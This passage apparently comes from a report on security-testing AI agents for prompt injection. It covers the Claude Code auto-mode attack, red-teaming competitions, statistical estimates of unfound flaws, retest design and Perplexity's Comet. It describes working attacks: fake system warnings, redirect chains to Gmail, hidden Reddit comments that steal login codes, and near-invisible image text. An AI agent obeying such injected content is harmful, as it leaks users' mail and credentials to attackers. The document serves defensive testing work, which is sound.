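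| Successes | 0 of 720 | 10 of 15 |

Both results can be right. They concern the same product and, for Opus 5, the same model, though Trajectory Labs used the mid-July version of Claude Code. The main difference was the attacker. A sample of attacks made for an older model contained nothing like the attack Rehberger built for Opus 5.

People also disagree about whether Rehberger's attack counts as prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had earlier responded to Anthropic's announcement by asking for more independent confirmation. He had also described a different attack, using a malicious software package, that he did not see how any version of auto mode could stop. When Rehberger's post appeared, Willison first treated the attack as prompt injection, but he later accepted a reader's objection that the agent had been misled by its environment and had never obeyed any instruction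 from the website. On a strict definition, then, the attack falls outside the category that Trajectory Labs tested, and the zero for indirect prompt injection stands, even though the user's computer has run a stranger's code. A null result covers only the harm as the testers defined it, and attackers can use methods that the definition excludes.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, quoted by The Next Web, the company called it a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier and "not a security guarantee". Anthropic had also written in August that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Those statements are fair, but they support a much weaker conclusion than many readers would draw from 720 failures in a row.

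AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack, which spreads hostile text across a software library's source code. When a user asks the agent to check the library for security flaws, the attack runs code on the user's machine. The paper lists Sonnet 5 among the affected models, though the commissioned test also found no successful attacks against that model.

### What a crowd of attackers adds

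A client might reasonably want more outside testers if a handful of testers can miss an attack that one outsider finds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

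Participants broke every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now superseded. The lower figure looks reassuring until one counts by scenario. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that the final results cover. (The organisers left out four scenarios from an opening round.)

The testers in the example engagement have time for 576 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would find nothing about one time in 18. For any single combination of entry channel and harmful outcome, which gets 19 attempts, they would find nothing 91% of the time. A ten-day test could therefore find nothing wrong with much of a product, even where a crowd of attackers would succeed.

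Breadth also brings in different kinds of attack. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the participants' strategies separately for agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen, and found only one strategy that ranked near the top in more than one of these settings. They then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with only ten days would benefit from starting with attacks that have succeeded against a resistant model.

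There were fewer separate searches than participants, though. A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The organisers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of them, every attack came from a single person. The attacks in the largest group presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

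A competition like this leaves out most of what a client wants to know about a particular product. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off their filters, and it disabled extended reasoning on most of the models. The scenarios used generic tools, and each attack had one turn with the agent. Participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, so their task was easier than a real attacker's. The results describe how models behave in 41 invented situations. They could help the maker of an email assistant choose a model, which is roughly the use CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests for such comparisons. The results can't show whether the maker's filter catches what the model misses, or what a hijacked assistant could reach with its users' permissions.

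An earlier competition shows what happens when attackers keep the attacks that work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and over 60,000 succeeded, or roughly 3%. The organisers built a benchmark from the collected attacks, and the attacks in it succeeded close to 100% of the time against every agent they were tested on. The two figures measure different things, but a real attacker can also reuse attacks that work, and so is in a position much closer to the second.

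### Completing a checklist

Testers can give the client a different kind of assurance by working through a checklist of known attack types. If none succeeds, they conclude that the product resists known attacks. That conclusion is justified only if the checklist includes the types that matter and a few failed attempts at each type are enough to show that the product resists the whole type.

Both conditions hold fairly well for some ordinary software flaws. One careful check is enough to establish whether a server runs a version with a published vulnerability, or whether a website accepts an expired login token. Testers can check the agent's web application and account system for many such flaws, and a checklist is the right tool for this.

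Testers don't yet have an agreed list of prompt injection techniques. *AutoPI* (2026), which uses a classification of techniques to direct an automated attacker, found that earlier work offered no fixed, shared classification for comparing attacks, benchmarks and defences. Kennedy and colleagues describe covering a system's whole "harm surface" as the main aim of red teaming, but they also report the criticism that popular lists of risks are too general to use readily in most engagements.

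Even the number of attack types depends on how the attacks are grouped. To sort the attacks in Gray Swan's competition, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in every submission. Software grouped the more than 150,000 resulting descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters. Another model reduced the clusters to a short list, which the researchers checked by hand before settling on 27 strategies. A tester who tried one example of each of the 27 could truthfully report complete coverage after skipping the great majority of the clusters.

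One attack's failure is weak evidence that others of its type will fail. In CAISI's experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newly developed attack did far better than the strongest known one, though most checklists would have put both under the same heading. A completed checklist therefore mainly shows that the testers covered every category on it.

### Trying every data path

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a product, what they want, and how they could get it. Testers who have one can base their conclusions on how the product works instead of on a list of known tricks. To do harm, hostile content has to enter the product somewhere and act through one of its tools. If the testers tried every path between the two, an attacker has no untried path left. An attack can be worded in endless ways, but a product with a few fixed tools has a limited number of paths, and testers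 who can read its code can list them.

The email assistant comes close to this best case. Its six channels and five harmful outcomes make 30 combinations. But an attacker may use two channels together. The 15 possible pairs add another 75 combinations, and there isn't time to test all 105. Under this argument, a path also counts as covered whether the testers spent two days on it or tried one weak email.

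A larger problem is that an agent can create paths that are missing from the map. A diagram of Claude Code might well have shown web content entering through the page-reading tool. But when that tool failed in Rehberger's attack, the agent fetched files another way and wrote a program that read them. Even a month of testing the page-reading tool might have revealed nothing about this route. Willison also quotes Rehberger's observation that, in a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command to stop it. Very few threat models would have included a safeguard keeping the attacker's program running.

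If an agent can run any command, a map of the routes content is supposed to take will probably be incomplete. Testers can more reliably list the files the agent's process can read, the credentials it can use and the addresses it can contact.

### When new findings become rare

Near the end of a test, the testers may say they have stopped finding anything new. This can be evidence that little remains undiscovered, depending on how they searched. When it is, statisticians have a method for estimating what remains, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find.

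*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method for estimating unseen species to fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of inputs for a program and checks for misbehaviour. Each input is like an animal caught in a forest, and each kind of program behaviour is like a species. Böhme proposed that the rare species found so far carry information about those not yet found. There are probably many more to find if many species have appeared exactly once, and few if every species has appeared dozens of times.

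The Good–Turing estimator, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next test shows a new kind. After *n* tests, the estimate is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If we set aside one of the *n* tests at random, it shows a kind that the others don't only if that kind appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such a test is *f*₁/*n*.

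Suppose software attacks the email assistant 500 times and succeeds 40 times, using nine different tricks. Five of the tricks appear several times and four appear once. The estimated chance that the next attack succeeds with a new trick is 4/500, or 0.8%. But this estimate depends on what the testers count as a trick. If every change of wording counts, all 40 successes used different tricks and the estimate is 8%. If the testers group successes by the repair that would stop them, and the 40 fall into three groups of several each, the estimate is zero. Testers who use this method therefore have to explain in their report how they grouped the successes.

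*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even when a fuzzer has found no error, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. To apply this to an assistant, testers count every kind of behaviour, including harmless ones. The assistant may ignore a hostile email, warn the user about it, ask for confirmation, or call the wrong tool to no effect. Suppose 720 failed attempts produce 25 kinds of behaviour, six of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new kind is 6/720, again about 0.8%. A successful attack would be a new kind of behaviour, so its estimated chance can't be higher.

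The estimate may still be far from the truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result by McAllester and Ortiz that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln 80/*n*) for *n* attempts, whatever the mix of kinds. For 720 attempts this limit is 19 percentage points, far more than an estimate of 0.8%. Reducing it to one point would take more than 250,000 attempts. The error will often be smaller in practice, but two people working for ten days make far too few attempts to rely on the method comfortably. For comparison, Google's fuzzing service was generating about ten trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote.

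The mathematics also treats the tests as independent draws from one fixed source, but when an email nearly succeeds, good testers write ten more like it. Böhme knew that many fuzzers also favour inputs that look promising. He ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as testing continued. But the estimates cover only what that fuzzer could have generated. A flaw outside its search space might never be found, even as the estimated chance of a discovery fell towards zero.

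A developer who checks the estimate every evening and stops testing the first time it is low enough will too often stop when it is low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks. On recorded sessions of real coding agents, it was tighter than the Good–Turing bounds used for comparison. The paper also suggests counting a failure as new if the developer's existing repairs would not have dealt with it.

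Li and colleagues assume that the test inputs are a random sample of what the agent will meet after launch, though they extend the method to imperfect automatic judges and to cases where the mix of tasks differs in a known way. They prove that, with a fixed source of tasks, the chance of an unseen failure never rises as testing continues and eventually approaches zero. This approach suits accidental failures. For example, a developer who wants to know how likely a coding agent is to damage a database in some way nobody has yet seen can test it on a sample of ordinary tasks and launch when the bound on that chance is low enough. Attackers break the fixed-source condition because they turn to other flaws once the developer repairs one. An attack that made up a negligible share of last month's inputs may make up most of next month's.

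### Thousands of copies of one attack

Findings can also become rare because the testers or their software are stuck. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this problem. Zorz describes the experiment in an article for Help Net Security, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), and asks how many of the thousands of successful attacks that a vendor boasts about were the same attack.

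Researchers compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Each attacked the same small open models on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers saved every attack that worked. On one model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. By the usual measures, PISmith was clearly the better tester.

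The researchers then retrained the models to resist the attacks in each collection, and tried three unfamiliar attack methods on the retrained models. Two of these methods kept revising their attacks, for about 250 attempts on each task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three methods hijacked.

| Model and method of retraining | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
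|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for resisting and finishing the task | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behaviour | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for resisting and finishing the task | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying correct behaviour | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. However, three of the four differences come to only one or two tasks, and their direction could easily be luck. The gap between 11 and 19 is more substantial. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages can't be generalised to typical tasks. The experiment does show fairly well that thousands of extra successes need not add any protection.

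To find out why, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to basic strategies and scored how well those strategies accounted for attacks from a source that neither tool had seen, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept discovering new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at around 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine stages, although the tool kept producing successful attacks.

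Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these compared the wording of the attacks. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. He and colleagues built an attacker that earns an extra reward for successful attacks that known strategies don't explain, and it scored about 0.60. That reward uses the same kind of score, so the comparison somewhat favours their tool. The agents they trained with the full system are better evidence, because methods that revise their attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks.

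Duplicates can therefore make the search look wider than it was. After the developer has trained the agent on them, the same tool may find almost nothing, and the client may mistake this for a sign that few flaws remain. In the competition, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that participants never came close to running out of attacks that worked. But Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies before counting, so their graph can't show how fast participants were finding new kinds of attack.

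Testers in a small engagement can do better by grouping successful attacks by hand according to the weakness each one exploits, then reporting the number of groups and the day each first appeared. Suppose the last new group appeared on day three and the testers found no others in the following week. That is some evidence that few other weaknesses remain if they spent the week changing their approach, but very little if they only reworded the attack from day three.

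### When the design prevents the harm

Every argument so far is an attempt to infer from a limited search that the attacks outside it would also fail. A design argument doesn't need that inference, because it starts from the assumption that the attacker has already fooled the model and is about whether the harm can still happen.

Böhme distinguishes testing from formal verification, in which software proves that a program has some property for every possible input. A verifier that finishes without finding a counterexample rules out the flaw it checks for, but a fuzzer can't do so even after a year of finding nothing. Few agents have a full proof of this sort, but a simple control can support the same reasoning on a small scale. For example, ordinary code can stop the email assistant from sending mail to any address the user hasn't approved.

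Testers can check such a control without finding wording that hijacks the model. They replace the model with a short script that makes whatever tool calls an attacker would want, and see whether a planted secret gets out. They don't need to repeat the test hundreds of times, because ordinary code normally gives the same result each time. If the script can't get the secret out through any tool, a hijacked model with the same permissions shouldn't be able to either, unless it finds a sequence of calls the testers didn't try. Two people could test every tool in the email assistant this way in a day or two.

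Auto mode doesn't support an argument of this kind, even where its rules sound absolute. Anthropic says the classifier should never approve sending a user's code or secrets somewhere external, but this rule only works if the classifier detects that a command would do so. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys. Rehberger's attack could still have run its code there, but there would have been little worth stealing and few places to send it. Dziemian and colleagues also conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough, and call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted content from directing it.

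Design arguments fail when the real product differs from the design. In July 2017, as Böhme recounts, a thief took $31 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw in the implementation of a protocol that others had formally verified. Isolation can have flaws too. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. More often, the product differs because its owner has allowed exceptions. A coding agent that can't contact anything is of limited use, so its owner lets it reach the site where the team stores its code, and stolen data can then leave through that site. Testers therefore need the list of exceptions as well as the isolation rule.

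A control may also work as intended and still fail to prevent other harms. A perfectly isolated coding agent can still write a hidden flaw into a program that its user later runs elsewhere. It is hard to see how ordinary code could keep a hostile email from distorting the email assistant's morning summary. The client's only evidence about that outcome comes from the testers' search, so the testers should spend on it many of the hours they save by checking the address list with a script.

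## Fixing flaws and testing the fixes

When testers find a way to hijack an agent, the client fixes the flaw and then needs to check that the fix works. Buyers of ordinary penetration tests do this with a retest. A retest is less conclusive for an agent, because the original attack may fail by chance or because of a small, unrelated change, and a reworded version may still succeed.

### What a conventional retest settles

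Many testing firms include one retest in their price if the client asks for it within a set window, commonly 30 to 90 days after the final report. The same firm usually does the retest, often with one of the original testers, who still has the notes. It rarely takes more than a day or two, because the tester checks only the reported flaws. The firm then reissues the report with a status beside each flaw, such as fixed, partly fixed or still open.

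Retesting with the same attack suits software that responds the same way each time. If a web form passed an attacker's commands to the database in March and rejects them in April, the developer has very probably fixed the code responsible. But the retest deadline favours small repairs, because a developer can add a filter rule in an afternoon but will miss the deadline if it takes five months to redesign how the assistant handles untrusted mail.

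A flaw marked "closed" may mean that a tester confirmed the repair, that the developer reported a repair nobody checked, or that the company decided there was nothing to repair. LayerX, a browser security company, told six vendors that a web page could steal a user's credentials by drawing their AI agents into a game with false rules. It lists OpenAI's Atlas browser as "Fixed", Perplexity's Comet as "Closed / ignored" and Anthropic's Chrome extension as "Patch failed", and says the other three vendors never replied. These are LayerX's own verdicts, and it doesn't describe how it tested the patches. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, repeats them and adds that the magazine had asked the vendors for comment.

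A client may also decide to leave a flaw unfixed. The maker of the email assistant might accept that a hostile email can distort the morning summary, because nobody knows how to prevent it. A useful record of that decision should include the flaw, how often the attack worked, who accepted the risk and why, anything that limits the damage, and a date or event that will prompt a review. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes something close to a public version of this record. The company puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, such as network access for its coding agent, because existing safeguards don't fully address the risks. It promises to remove each label once the safeguards are sufficient.

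### Four ways to retest an agent

Suppose the testers in the example engagement found that an email disguised as a notice from the mail administrator made the assistant forward private messages in 6 of 20 tries. The client has since added a warning to the system prompt and a rule to the filter. The client could now order any of four retests.

| Retest | What the testers do | What a clean result supports | What it can miss |
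|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Send the original email again, many times | This text now works rarely or never on this configuration | The same trick in other words |
| Variant test | Change the wording, language, format, entry channel, and the tool that carries the data out | The repair covers more than one text | Attacks unlike the original |
| Regression suite | Have software rerun all past successful attacks after every change to the product | Old attacks have not come back | Attacks that nobody has found yet |
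| Fresh attempt | Bring in new people, who choose their own methods | These people found no way in with the time they had | Whatever they lacked the skill or time to find |

The replay comes first because it takes little effort and a single successful attack shows that the fix has failed. If the replayed attack fails, the variant test matters more, since a filter rule that matches the words "mail administrator" would stop the original email but not the same attack written as a notice from the payroll department. UK AISI's rounds of testing with OpenAI in 2025 combined a variant test with something close to a fresh attempt, because the testers attacked each strengthened prototype with whatever they thought might work.

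A regression suite loses value as developers get used to it. They see which attacks fail the build and adjust the prompt until those attacks stop working, so the product resists the attacks in the suite but may not resist others. The client can slow this down by withholding some variants of each attack from the people who write the fixes.

All four retests also need to include ordinary mail, because a useless assistant that refuses to read any message containing an instruction would otherwise pass all of them.

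### Comet before and after its launch

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity, an AI search company. Its assistant reads the page the user has open and can operate the browser, including on sites where the user is logged in. Perplexity hired an outside firm, Trail of Bits, to attack these features before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the April 2025 audit.

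The auditors started with a threat model that divided the product into two trust zones. The user's machine held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers hosted the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history moved data between the zones, so the auditors looked for ways to use those tools against the user.

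Four techniques worked. A hostile page could present its demands as directions for summarising it, as a security check, as a message from the system, or as a request from the user. The auditors built five attacks from these techniques, and each one sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server after the user asked for a summary of the page:

- A fake anti-abuse check told the assistant to copy the text of a second page, which redirected to Gmail.
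- A page claimed to come in three fragments that the assistant had to collect and join, and the first fragment redirected to Gmail.
- Another version of the fragments attack added a threatening system warning.
- A fake "validator" took the emails and reported that the content was safe.
- One page posed as the user and authorised the sharing of personal data, then sent the assistant to a second page that collected it.

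Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the same post that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits refers readers to Perplexity for details of the fixes and doesn't say whether it retested them.

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025. On 25 July, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, reported another attack. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a Reddit comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

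Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and made a first fix. Brave retested the next day and found it incomplete. On 13 August, Brave's last test before publication indicated that Perplexity had patched the flaw. Brave published the details on 20 August, then tested again. In an update to the post, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated "the kind of attack described here", and that they had reported it to Perplexity a second time.

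PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying of the August report, "This vulnerability is fixed." The statement added that Perplexity had a robust bounty programme and had worked directly with Brave on the repair. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Brave's update, because Perplexity may have stopped the attack that Brave sent it but not similar ones. If so, repeating the original attack would have suggested that the fix worked, and only testing variants would have shown that it was incomplete.

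PPC Land writes that in late August LayerX reported a way to steal data through a crafted link, and that Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" and marked the report "not applicable". According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Brave reported on 1 October that Comet also obeyed text hidden in images. Pale blue writing on a yellow background, nearly invisible to a person, reached the model when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. Willison noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether Perplexity had mitigated this. The day after Brave published the post, Perplexity's security team wrote that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry".

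### Why an audited browser was still open to attack

Perplexity bought a competent audit and says it closed the gaps, but it was dealing with a serious flaw 16 days after launch. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

The audit's scope may have excluded the weakness, but this is the least likely of the four explanations. Both teams put hostile text on a web page, waited for the user to request a summary, and had the assistant read Gmail. Brave's attack differed in that it put the text in a comment on somebody else's site and used a public reply to carry the data out. The agreed scope could have excluded posting on other companies' sites or Perplexity's own login system, but Trail of Bits doesn't publish the scope. The screenshot flaw is harder to explain because nobody has said whether the April version took screenshots.

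The auditors clearly found indirect prompt injection, but they could easily have missed hidden comments or public replies. They might equally have found these and left them out of a blog post.

The evidence best fits an incomplete repair. Brave traced its attack to Comet's failure to separate the user's instructions from the page's content, and the auditors likewise recommended a clear boundary between instructions and outside content. A developer can block five particular attacks without building that boundary. Perplexity's repairs for the flaw Brave found fell short twice, which makes it more plausible that earlier repairs had too. The attack that LayerX reported to Perplexity on 20 October also hints at this. Its game page sent the agent to an innocent-looking address that redirected to a site where the user had logged in, and four of the five attacks in April had used the same trick.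 But nobody has published a replay of the April attacks on the version that Perplexity launched, so the incomplete repair remains an inference.

Perplexity may also have introduced the flaw after April. It could have changed the model, the prompt or the tools in the three months before Brave's report, and any of those changes could have undone a good repair. The same uncertainty affects Brave's own tests. Comet seemed safe on 13 August and vulnerable some time after 20 August, either because Brave tried more variants or because Perplexity changed something.

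Running both sets of attacks on both the April and July versions could settle much of this. If Brave's attack worked on the April version, the flaw already existed then. If the auditors' attacks worked on the July version, the repairs were incomplete or had stopped working. An old copy of the browser would not be enough for this test, because the agent sessions ran on Perplexity's servers, which only Perplexity could reconstruct.

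Outsiders have very little information to judge by. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, lists no third-party testing in its *Comet* entry, although Trail of Bits had audited the product. The index's compilers were also unsure which model Comet used.

### Why a failed replay proves little

The auditors had accidentally misspelled three words in their fake system warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concluded that the attack needed the errors to work. The company doesn't say how often it ran each version, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

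Suppose a client retests only by replaying the attack, and whoever copies it from the report corrects the spelling. The attack fails, and the client closes the finding without having fixed anything. Similarly, if the auditors had spelled the words correctly in the original test, they might have recorded that Comet resisted fake system warnings.

A much larger experiment compares unchanged injections with revised ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected tens of thousands of injections, most of them from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read. Perplexity co-wrote the paper, and Polley is among its authors. The researchers tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks. For each task and model, software first tried the original injection. If that failed, one model studied the agent's run to work out why, and another rewrote the injection. The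 rewriting model could change the injection's wording, formatting or position, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The software stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts.

Some of the increase could come from trying more often. The table's last column therefore gives the highest success rate to expect from 64 independent tries without revision, calculated from the rate for one try.

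| Target model | Original text, one try | Up to 64 tries with revision | Ceiling for 64 tries without revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |

For the last three models, repetition can't explain the result, so the rewriting must account for much of it. For Sonnet 5, the figures don't show whether repetition or rewriting mattered more. The experiment is not strictly a retest, because these injections had not succeeded against the models before and nobody had fixed anything. It still shows how badly someone can be misled by assuming that revised versions of a text will fail because the original did.

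Results also depended on the attacker's goal. Revised attacks got Sonnet 5 to give the attacker's answer in 40.57% of the relevant tasks, but got it to change something, such as a file or a message, in only 7.90%. A variant test of the email assistant would therefore need to count misleading summaries and stolen mail separately.

Chen and colleagues also found that a model can recognise an attack and still follow it. Across 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it had flagged when the researchers asked only whether the page contained an attack. If a client tries to fix a flaw by teaching the model to recognise injections, its testers have to run the whole task to find out whether the fix works.

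Detectors can also flag harmless content. The best general model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven. A small detector that the researchers trained for the job wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40%, depending on the page format. They could measure this cleanly because every hostile page in their collection has a matching version without the injection. Testers can do the same by sending the assistant each hostile email a second time with the attack removed and checking that it still does its job.

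### How many runs a retest needs

How many times should the testers replay the administrator email? That depends on what the client wants to claim.

To claim only that the repair had some effect, the testers need enough failures in a row that the streak would be unlikely if the attack's success rate hadn't changed. If the attack succeeded in 6 of 20 tries before the repair, a rate of 30%, nine failures in a row would happen by luck about 4% of the time. But 6 successes in 20 tries are also compatible with a true rate as low as 12%, and at that rate the testers would need 24 failures. For an attack that originally worked 80% of the time, they would need only two.

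Testers need far more runs to claim that the attack now works very rarely. The table uses the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate when no run succeeds, and assumes that each manual run takes ten minutes.

| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | under 2 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 hours |
| 59 | just under 5% | 10 hours |
| 299 | just under 1% | 50 hours |

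Even after ten clean replays, an attack may still work one time in four. The 1% bound is not very reassuring either if an attacker can send the email to hundreds of users.

Establishing a bound below 1% for each of five separate flaws takes 1,495 runs. That is about 31 tester-days by hand, and the original engagement had 20. The runs should be automated instead. Ten copies of an automated tester, at two minutes per run, would finish in five hours and cost about $300 at 20 cents a run.

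The runs have to be independent, so each one needs a new session, a clean mailbox and an empty memory. Otherwise the assistant may refuse the fiftieth email because it remembers the first. Running one text 299 times gives a bound for that text alone. If the testers instead generate 299 variants with software and run each once, the bound applies to the average variant the software would write, which is closer to what the client wants to know.

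### Changes that call for a new test

Any component of the configuration can change after a retest, and different changes call for different tests.

| Change | Example for the email assistant | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider moves the assistant to a new version | All past attacks, then new variants, because another model may fail on other texts |
| System prompt | The developer tells the assistant to ask the user fewer questions | Attacks that a question to the user used to stop |
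| Tools | The assistant gains access to a calendar | Every route in and out through the calendar, alone and together with email |
| Permissions | The assistant can read shared mailboxes | Past attacks, aimed at the newly reachable mail |
| Safeguards | The developer loosens the filter to reduce false alarms | Attacks that only the filter stopped |

An update can affect an agent's security even when it looks unrelated to security. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes list new builds of the company's AI browser on 24 February, 3 March and 10 March 2026. The February build made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. An agent that gets through more emails also reads more text from strangers. There is no evidence that the change made Atlas less secure, but a test from January could not have shown whether it did.

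A result can also go out of date even if the product has not changed, because attackers improve. Wallace and colleagues reported that by July 2026 the commonly used robustness tests had become too easy to measure further progress in OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI's previous models had not become weaker since their earlier tests, but The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that they were "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red, its new automated attacker.

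### Fixed dates, continuous testing and bug bounties

Many companies buy a penetration test once a year, but that is too long to wait between tests of an agent. Fixed dates let the client book good testers well ahead and get an outsider's report on a known version. But a test before launch with a yearly repeat would have covered only one version of OpenAI's Atlas. OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working, more than two months before the second test.

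OpenAI instead tested Atlas continuously. In December 2025 its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, including strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. In the example OpenAI published, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a hostile email in the user's inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and delivered the update to all Atlas users.

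This is much faster than waiting for an outside firm to become available, and OpenAI's attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which few outsiders can. But it leaves outsiders with less to check. OpenAI gave no success rates for the old and new versions when it announced the update, and the company had found the attacks, made the repair and judged it. The newly trained agent could also have picked up weaknesses the old one lacked. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be "fully 'solved'".

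OpenAI discontinued Atlas and moved its browsing agent into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, with support for downloads, several tabs and account logins. The Atlas test results, including LayerX's "Fixed" label, therefore describe a product that is no longer offered. Some of the repair may have carried over with the agent, but only a test of the new product can show that.

Safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement also need retests. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that disables or restricts features an attacker could use to extract data. Web browsing, for example, can reach only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that by November researchers had bypassed the mode with HTML pop-ups and reached a user's entire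 chat history, forcing OpenAI to patch it. A regression suite for such a control can be short, but somebody has to run it when the surrounding application changes.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for flaws they report, at any time and on whatever version is live. They bring in people the company would never have thought to hire. But nobody records the hours researchers spend finding nothing, so a month without reports may mean that the product is secure or that researchers were looking elsewhere. The company also decides which flaws qualify. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for AI safety problems, including attacks that hijack a user's agent, on condition that the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time.

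Requiring a minimum success rate filters out flukes and attacks that engineers can't easily reproduce and repair. But it works poorly for retesting. If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the attack no longer qualifies, yet someone who sends it to ten users still has a 97% chance of hijacking at least one. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case when they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

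The maker of the email assistant could cover much of this gap cheaply. If its regression suite held 40 past attacks and ran each one 30 times before every release, ten automated testers could finish the 1,200 runs in four hours for $240. The suite would miss an attack that had started working again about 4% of the time if the attack's success rate was 10%, and 21% of the time if it was 5%. Outside testers could then spend their days on attacks that aren't in the suite, whenever the model or the tools change.

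## Reporting results to clients, customers and users

Most people who rely on a security test read only a summary of the testers' report, written by someone else.

Suppose the maker of the email assistant kept all four of its exclusions, so the testers spent their 96 hours on attacks that start from the body of an email or an attachment. They made 576 attempts and six worked, all with the email disguised as a notice from the mail administrator. The client made a repair, and one tester spent two days retesting. The original email failed 30 times out of 30, but three of 30 reworded versions still extracted private messages. The client then changed the filter again and launched the product without another retest.

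### One finding in four documents

The client and the testing firm might describe this finding in four documents, each for a wider audience than the last.

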